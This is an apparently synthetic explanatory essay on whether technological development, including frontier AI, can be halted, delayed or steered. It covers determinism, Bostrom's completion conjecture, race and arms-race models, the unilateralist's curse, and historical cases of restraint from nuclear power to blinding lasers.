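# Can the development of advanced technology be halted or steered, and what follows when no expert can guarantee the outcome?

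## What does it mean to say that technology cannot be stopped?

Technology, in the broad sense that historians and philosophers give the word, includes machines and also the techniques and knowledge behind them. Whether people can hold back its development, or choose its direction, is an old question in both disciplines. It becomes a question of public policy whenever a new technology offers large gains and threatens serious harm, as with nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and, at present, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A common reply in such debates is that technological progress cannot be stopped. That sentence can stand for at least four different claims:

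- **Technological determinism:** technology develops by its own logic, and society adapts to it.
- **The completion conjecture:** all important capabilities that are physically possible arrive in the end, unless research and development effectively cease.
- **The rivalry claim:** companies and states compete so hard that none of them can afford to stop now.
- **The adaptation claim:** resistance is pointless, so the sensible course is to prepare for whatever comes.

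Determinism is a thesis about how history works. The completion conjecture is about an unspecified time in the future, the rivalry claim is about the present, and the adaptation claim is advice. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### Halting, delaying and steering

The word "stopped" is also ambiguous. Halting a technology means stopping work on it for as long as the decision holds. Delaying it means making it arrive later than it otherwise would. Steering it means changing which version people build, in what order, or for what use. A halt may not cause a delay. Suppose one country halts work on a new weapon for ten years while its neighbours carry on. The weapon may still arrive as soon as it would have without the halt. Restraint is the general term for a deliberate decision not to develop or deploy a technology that one could pursue.

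A technology can also stop at one stage and not at another. Research establishes whether and how something is possible, development turns the finding into a working product, deployment puts the product into service, and wide use follows if many people or institutions take it up. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) pointed to the aeolipile, a small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria invented in antiquity, long before anyone built a steam-mill. He also described the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England. It did not take root in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand, but it succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

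Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the use of the banned substances, while production and consumption remained widespread. His explanation is that researchers mostly work in the open and depend on funding and reputation, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty, whereas criminal suppliers have already accepted the risk. He concludes that bans affect research and commercialisation more than they affect the technologies themselves.

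### Does technology follow its own logic?

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner's 1967 article revived the debate among historians of technology. He split Marx's remark into the questions of whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given level of technology imposes a particular social order.

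Heilbroner thought technology develops in a fixed sequence, and he offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. Technology also seems to advance without great leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he believed scientists could predict in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

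He thought two constraints explained this evidence. Builders cannot go far beyond what people know, and they cannot go beyond what the industry of their time can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder because a steam engine required accurate casting of large iron parts, which in turn required a metal-working industry with its own accumulated capital and specialised trades.

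Heilbroner called this only a prima facie case. The argument from prediction is the weakest part, since one of the works he cites lists embarrassing forecasts. Simultaneous invention is better evidence, but it shows only that a discovery within reach is likely to occur to several people who are looking for it. It doesn't show that a society will look, and Heilbroner limited his thesis to societies that want to develop productive technology.

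Heilbroner was more guarded about technology's effect on the social order. A factory requires a different workforce and chain of command from a craft workshop. But the Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of capitalist countries and a different political system, so Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". He also confined the problem to one period, in which market economies and science had released technical change while the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He wrote that this period would last until the public gained far more control over technology. The best-known modern defence of determinism therefore treats runaway technology as a condition that politics could end.

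The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the fear that technology has escaped human control. It describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have. Dotson (2015) credits Winner with the first analysis of what determinism implies for politics. In a 1980 essay, Winner wrote that people have the most latitude for choice when a technique is first introduced, and that this latitude shrinks as equipment, investment and habit build up around it. His account leaves room for choice, though readers often count him among the determinists.

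From about the 1980s, a generation of sociologists and historians known as social constructivists rejected technological determinism. They studied how particular technologies came about and found people with competing interests, rival designs and many dead ends. In the bicycle's early years, for example, nothing settled what it would look like. "Determinist" became a word that scholars used mainly for their opponents. The idea remained popular outside universities, and Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, presented a version for general readers in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Kelly accepted that specific products depend on human choice, but argued that the broad kinds of technology arrive in much the same order whoever builds them.

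Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism, has tried to reconcile the two camps. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he argued that the constructivists had studied small-scale questions with methods to match, then dismissed the large-scale patterns those methods could not explain. His example was Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which was so regular that engineers could predict it years ahead. Dafoe explains such patterns through military and economic competition. Critics of determinism have long argued that technology only opens a door, and he replied that this competition "forces us through". Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a company in the competition he describes, so he knows it closely but also has a stake in how people see it.

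To refute the determinist claim that technology develops in a fixed sequence, someone would need to find two isolated societies that both sought productive technology but went through its main stages in different orders. Nobody in this debate has done so. Heilbroner's evidence already counts against the stronger claim that society merely adapts to technology, since the same interchangeable parts failed in two countries and flourished in a third because of policy, custom and wages. A rough order still holds, with electricity coming before nuclear power, but it has little bearing on whether people can halt a particular technology once it comes within reach.

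### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a more careful version than usual of the claim that technology cannot be stopped. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

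The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices, and it doesn't predict when a capability will be developed. Bostrom compares the space of possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first and how fast, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. A capability that funders neglect will still arrive, either indirectly or because general progress has made it so easy to develop directly that very little effort is needed.

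Long delays are therefore compatible with the conjecture. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, but a working version of most of it was not built until 1991, although Sandberg notes that engineers of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The delay of some 170 years still made a great difference to the people who lived during it.

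Technologies could also have arrived in a different order. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to follow long-range sea voyages, and he argues that the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Bostrom also accepts that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

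Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people try. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, for example because of permanent restraint, even though research in general continues. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant if research as a whole ceased, for example through a collapse of civilisation, because it applies only if research continues.

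Sandberg concedes that the conjecture cannot be literally true of every machine. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while time and resources are finite, so some fairly simple machines will never exist. He finds this objection uninteresting and instead considers the claim that an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability if somebody needed or wanted it. This claim is weaker than Bostrom's, because it would still hold if a civilisation could build some terrible weapon but never did.

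No historical record can settle whether the conjecture is true, because a technology that people have avoided for a century may still arrive in the next one. For the same reason, a legislator cannot use the conjecture to judge whether a ban would hold for 20 years. Some possible technologies could end civilisation, which Sandberg sees as a good reason for coordinated action to keep the conjecture from coming true, rather than for resignation.

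### Rivalry, and the advice to adapt

The rivalry claim is about incentives under particular conditions and needs no theory of history. In Dafoe's account, a group that adopts a useful technology gains an advantage, and other groups must then follow or lose resources to it. A case in which rivals had the means and motive to proceed but held back would refute the claim that rivalry always prevents stopping. The weaker claim, that rivalry makes stopping difficult, would survive many such cases.

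The adaptation claim is the one most likely to shape policy. Winner observed some 25 years ago that, whatever scholars thought, most people believed they "must scramble to catch up" with developments that were not open to deliberation. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), finds the same belief in current American politics. His main example is an October 2025 video lecture in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years and proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance for all. Zachary thinks Sanders treats AI as a force that acts on society from outside. This reading is somewhat harsh, since Sanders insists that the bad outcome is avoidable, but his remedies do concern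 what society should do once the technology is here, not whether companies should build it.

One example of opposition that changed a technology's timing, design or use, with benefits that outweighed the drawbacks, would refute the adaptation claim. The claim also does not follow from the completion conjecture, because a capability that is certain to arrive eventually may still arrive later, in a safer form, or after a defence against it. Dafoe makes the best case for something close to the adaptation claim. He argues that people who want to influence history need a realistic picture of where their efforts will last and where the system will cancel them out. This is a reason to choose carefully what to resist, but not to give up resisting. Believing the adaptation claim can also help make it true, if the people with the power to intervene decide that intervention is hopeless.

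### Inevitability in the US Senate

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, coded their testimony in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into themes. Three shared beliefs stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve the nation's values and interests.

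William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never explicitly called AI inevitable, but by Leach's account he presented only two options: gradual public release, or secret development followed by sudden release. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months.

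Leach argues that the belief narrowed the debate. Once senators took the development of AI as given, they stopped considering laws to slow it, even though Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. That left regulation at a later stage. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for instance, asked for rules on the deployment of AI in specific uses, not on the technology itself.

The quotations show that several influential people talked this way, but they are weaker evidence that the industry taught senators to do so. Leach coded the material alone, the study is a preprint, and she doesn't report how often each theme occurred. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so the senator used the image first. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list shows only eight of the 21 with current affiliations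 solely in that industry. Five more have past or partial ties to it, including Bengio, who wanted a pause. Elsewhere she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which does not match the list.

The statements also make different claims. Dally's point concerns algorithms that are already public, and it does not settle whether a government could prevent the training of a new, larger model. Blumenthal's gold rush comparison is a version of the rivalry claim, and a legislature could supply the law enforcers he describes as missing. Leach notes that industry representatives called AI inevitable in their testimony but also warned that anything beyond light regulation would make it stagnate. If regulation could make AI stagnate, it could delay AI, at least in the United States. Its effect elsewhere would depend on what foreign developers did in the meantime.

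## Why does development tend to continue even when many people object?

Companies, laboratories and governments usually decide whether to build a technology, not the people who object to it. Profit and military rivalry give these organizations reasons to go ahead that the objectors do not share. If one of them refuses, another may make the same discovery independently, and anyone who wants to try can still use what has already been published.

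### Profit and military rivalry

A company collects the profit from a risky product but bears only part of the loss if the product does harm. Suppose a product would earn a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the profit. But a company worth $20 billion cannot pay out more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million, and going ahead looks like a good decision to the company.

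Competition can push developers to take risks even when they alone would bear the loss. In the mathematical model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures spend less and move faster than those who follow them, but run a personal risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly faced a similar choice between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not account for them. Because the game was idealised, the result is better evidence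 about competitive pressure than about how a real company would weigh a disaster.

The prospect of profit doesn't always lead people to develop a technology quickly. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

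Fear of a military rival can lead a state to build a weapon it would prefer nobody had, even if the threat turns out to be smaller than it seemed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger the reaction, so a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which in this account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

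### Would someone else discover it anyway?

Heilbroner used simultaneous invention as evidence that technology develops in a fixed sequence. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of such cases, with about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In an earlier paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he made the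 stronger claim that every discovery is in principle a multiple one, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such cases are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which Clancy takes to imply a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists register nearly all their protein models before publication, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first involved about 0.02% of successful American patent applications. Clancy calculates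 that if a scientist abandons an idea, and the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years.

These are averages over all ideas, most of them minor. Clancy also finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already expect to be big, which are the ones that tend to cause public controversy. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles, comes closer to Merton's view and finds that breakthroughs typically emerge as multiple discoveries. It counts papers as the same discovery if they independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. This definition is generous because two papers can displace the same work without finding the same thing.

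Wars provide a different kind of evidence, because they stop scientists from reading each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy describes how the two sides' papers grew less similar in topic each year. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When it ended, Persi Diaconis of Harvard took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done extensive work on such problems. So capable people can go decades without making a discovery that is within their reach, and secrecy can sometimes delay a discovery for a long time.

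Secrecy is of little use after publication, because a government cannot make people forget what they have read, even if it forbids them to use it. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. Scientists have more control before they publish. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Grace describes how authors could send a paper to a journal to establish their claim to a finding, but ask the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Even after publication, a reader of *The Progressive* would still have needed nuclear material and a factory to build a bomb.

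### The arithmetic of many actors

If several actors could build a technology, it arrives as soon as one of them builds it. Suppose that each of *n* actors independently builds it with probability *p*. The chance that all refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The following numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real technology.

| Number of actors | Chance that each one builds | Chance that at least one builds |
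|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |

In the first row, each actor is very likely to refrain, but the technology will probably still arrive. Reducing the number of capable actors or making each one more reluctant greatly lowers that probability.

The assumption that actors decide independently is weak. Without it, if 20 actors each have a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if they all look at the same evidence and always reach the same decision, and 100% if they are bidding for a contract that exactly one of them is bound to win. Merton's explanation of multiple discoveries is a reason to doubt independence, because he thought that scientists who had never met were "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Two laboratories with no contact can still be likely to start or stop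 at the same time. A frightening accident might make all 20 actors hold back, and a war might make most of them proceed.

Counting the actors is also difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Setting *n* to 72 would be a mistake, because a small university group and a large company do not have the same chance of success, and many programmes depend on the same published research.

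### The unilateralist's curse

The formula doesn't explain why anyone would build something harmful, but Bostrom and colleagues show that honest mistakes are enough, even if every actor cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

In one model, each actor estimates an initiative's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If a harmful initiative has a true value of −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a single actor will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Whether the initiative happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, even when the average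 estimate is sensible.

An actor who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly. In one version of the model, the estimated value an actor should require before proceeding rises from 0 for a lone actor to 0.54 when there are two and 1 when there are four. Actors can also share evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. National laws can determine whether the initiative proceeds within a country, but the country that views it most favourably may still permit it.

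The curse also works in reverse. If any one member of a group can block a plan, the most pessimistic member decides, as when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council uses its veto. This makes a worldwide halt to a technology harder to achieve. A country that thinks the halt is a mistake can refuse to sign, and a country that signs can later change its mind and start building.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their case against acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes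 better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries may have deferred too much to authority, so some extra boldness did good. The historical argument is strongest for actions that people could correct if they went wrong, and much weaker for releasing something that nobody could recall.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so when µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

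The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. These effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about causing a disaster,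 while the benefit of giving up safety stays the same.

The table shows the probability of disaster under the paper's formulas when µ = 2 and *e* = 1, values chosen here for illustration.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this example. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Lower enmity reduces the danger. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, halving enmity (*e*) reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

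Adding teams to a race can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping capabilities secret may make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would require.

A more basic limitation is that teams in the model cannot decline to race. They choose only how carefully to build, so the model describes the dangers of a race without showing that anyone has to join it.

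### "If we do not, someone else will"

A common argument for building a dangerous technology is that someone else will build it anyway. Taken literally, this means that one actor's refusal makes no difference, which assumes that someone else is certain to build it just as soon. Suppose instead that one actor is certain to build it and 19 others each have an independent 5% chance of doing so. If the first actor drops out, the probability that somebody builds it falls from 100% to 62%. The others may also take longer.

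People who make the argument usually have an arms race in mind. Grace set out the payoffs of such a race between two sides, A and B. A side loses 1 unit by building weapons, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 units from the other. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| Arms race | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1, −1 | +9, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, +9 | 0, 0 |

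Suppose each of two rivals is better off building a technology whatever the other does. Both will then build it, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify it as the model behind the case for racing, which they reject.

Grace then changed one assumption. If either side builds, both now lose everything they have, including the side that built first.

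| Certain disaster | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

If A believes that the technology means near-certain death, it should expect to be better off holding back, whatever B does. If B is going to build, A gains nothing by building too and only wastes the cost.

Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also considered a 50% chance of disaster, with the survivors continuing the original arms race. Each side then does best by copying the other. With Grace's payoffs, A should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy B if it is between 45% and 90%, and always hold back if it is higher. Grace invented the payoffs, so the exact thresholds don't apply to real decisions. But they show that the best choice in the same rivalry can reverse depending on how dangerous the technology is.

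The best explanation is that rivals may disagree about the danger. Suppose rival A puts the chance of disaster at 70% and rival B puts it at 10%. B will build whatever A does. A would prefer that nobody built, but given B's choice, A expects to lose 8 units by building and 10 by holding back. So A builds too, even though it thinks disaster is likely.

This result depends heavily on how bad it would be for A if B won. Grace's payoffs assign the same loss, 10 units, to defeat and to the disaster. If A lost only 2 units by being defeated, it would expect to lose 7.6 by holding back and 8 by building, so it would hold back even though B was going ahead. Grace recounts suggesting to friends that a foreign project that made its AI safe would probably produce a similarly good future. The friends answered that the rivals might be more foolish or might use the technology to make bad values permanent,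 and that so much would be at stake if humanity survived that even a small difference could justify racing.

In another of Grace's models, the players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one scenario, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and one player puts everything into speed. The other player still does best by putting everything into safety, even though this gives up any chance of winning. Grace says that these models probably aren't very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust anyone who treats racing as obviously correct.

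In the 70% case, B's confidence causes the trouble, and good evidence could change it. B would die in the disaster too, so B has every reason to want an accurate estimate of the danger. Information about the danger can therefore ease a race, even though information about who is ahead can make it worse. But racing can also keep that evidence from reaching B. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes open debate about the risks harder.

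## Which technologies have been halted or delayed, and under what conditions?

Past cases of restraint can test the claim that rivalry always prevents people from stopping a technology. Three attempts to collect such cases found about 40 cases, about 160 cases and three cases. The totals differ because the collectors counted different things.

### Three collections of cases

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly looks for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past 1,000 years. He counts only official bans on a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation, and finds about 40. A handful lasted for centuries. By his account, Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century and Ming China outlawed ships of exploration for three. Most bans ended about as soon as the technology would have become obsolete anyway. Kelly concludes that prohibitions only postpone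 a technology, and that one banned in one place will thrive in another.

He also finds that bans have become shorter over time, but his chart of their durations includes only bans that have ended. Such a chart drawn in 2010 could show a ban from 1510 lasting up to 500 years, but a ban from 1980 lasting at most 30. Recent bans on the chart would look short even if most recent bans were still in force.

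The oldest cases are also uncertain. Sandberg calls the Chinese sea bans a "highly debatable" example, because they were meant to stop piracy and insurgency, and their purpose and severity changed from one dynasty to the next. He finds little evidence for another often-cited case, the Ottoman ban on printing. That story may owe more to Europeans trying to explain why the empire was backward.

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal website Verfassungsblog, describes a selection. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller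 planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Other cases on the list involve no restraint. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the weak batteries of the time are an obvious alternative explanation. He says that concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure was decisive in only "a few cases". The 160 cases are therefore candidates for investigation, and far fewer are confirmed cases of restraint.

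AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* used the narrowest definition. It looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back over harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other candidates it has not investigated, including chlorofluorocarbons, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The cases can show how restraint happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because the researchers went looking for successful examples.

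### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

These are the group's estimates of what people gave up in the three cases.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, in some countries | Political decisions, local protest and reactions to accidents |
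| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in total | Ethics boards had little to gain from approving them |

The first two case studies share the title *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023). One covers geoengineering, specifically spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, which a large country could easily afford. Until 2006, a taboo on writing about the idea limited publication to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a respected scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Scientists proposed two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Heninger thinks no country has gone ahead mainly because governments want evidence that the risks are small, and opponents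 have blocked the experiments that might provide it.

Critics reply that small experiments could never provide it. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) argue that ordinary changes in clouds and ocean currents would swamp the effect of any small test. They also say that the same quantity of particles might cool the planet by anywhere from less than 1°C to 3°C after ten years. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports a warning from more than 40 experts that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous, although their study concentrated on polar proposals. If the critics are right, holding back has cost much less than the trillions of dollars estimated in the table.

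The losses from delay are easier to estimate for nuclear power, because it already works. AI Impacts reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger attributes this to increasingly strict and frequently changing safety rules. He estimates that using cheaper nuclear plants instead of coal for 20% of American electricity would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year, and that replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money. The comparison with gas has become more relevant, because by 2022 gas supplied twice as much American electricity as coal.

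Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last plants in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of the German plants cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, 94% of voters rejected the plan. By contrast, France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

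These countries restrained the deployment of nuclear power, and this also hindered its development. Manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Rick Korzekwa argues in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that fewer new plants and fewer small design experiments slowed this learning, which made nuclear power less competitive.

The third case, vaccine challenge trials, is the weakest. In these trials, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and deliberately expose them to the disease instead of waiting for them to catch it naturally. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have made covid vaccines available two months earlier, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. Its second method gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives. The two-month figure assumes that researchers could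 have finished preparing by July 2020, but preparation takes at least eight months, according to the same study. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists identified the virus, they would have been ready in September and finished the trial in November, at about the same time as the conventional trials.

Some experts also doubted that challenge trials were necessary. The infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke said in Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* that the disease was common enough in the United States to run conventional trials with 30,000–40,000 participants for each vaccine. A challenge trial usually has fewer than 100. The case is more convincing as an example of how incentives encourage caution. The ethics boards that review medical research in the United States get little credit if a trial succeeds and a lot of blame if it goes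 wrong.

The benefits to society were enormous in all three cases, but Korzekwa isn't sure that any company or government could have kept much of the value for itself. He cannot say whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and he considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to it. Most people who would benefit from cleaner air, for example, would never pay the nuclear company that provided it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier, but Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. A government that closes reactors at its voters' request may even gain politically.

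### Blinding lasers

Restraint is harder with military technologies, because a state that holds back may face an enemy that doesn't. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to Louise Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban (*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1996). The committee held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons would do, partly because opponents of the ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him.

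Governments began to take blinding laser weapons seriously in 1995, when the weapons were about to go on sale. In January the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose a ban outright. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and in July 51 members of Congress asked the Secretary of Defense to prohibit deliberate blinding.

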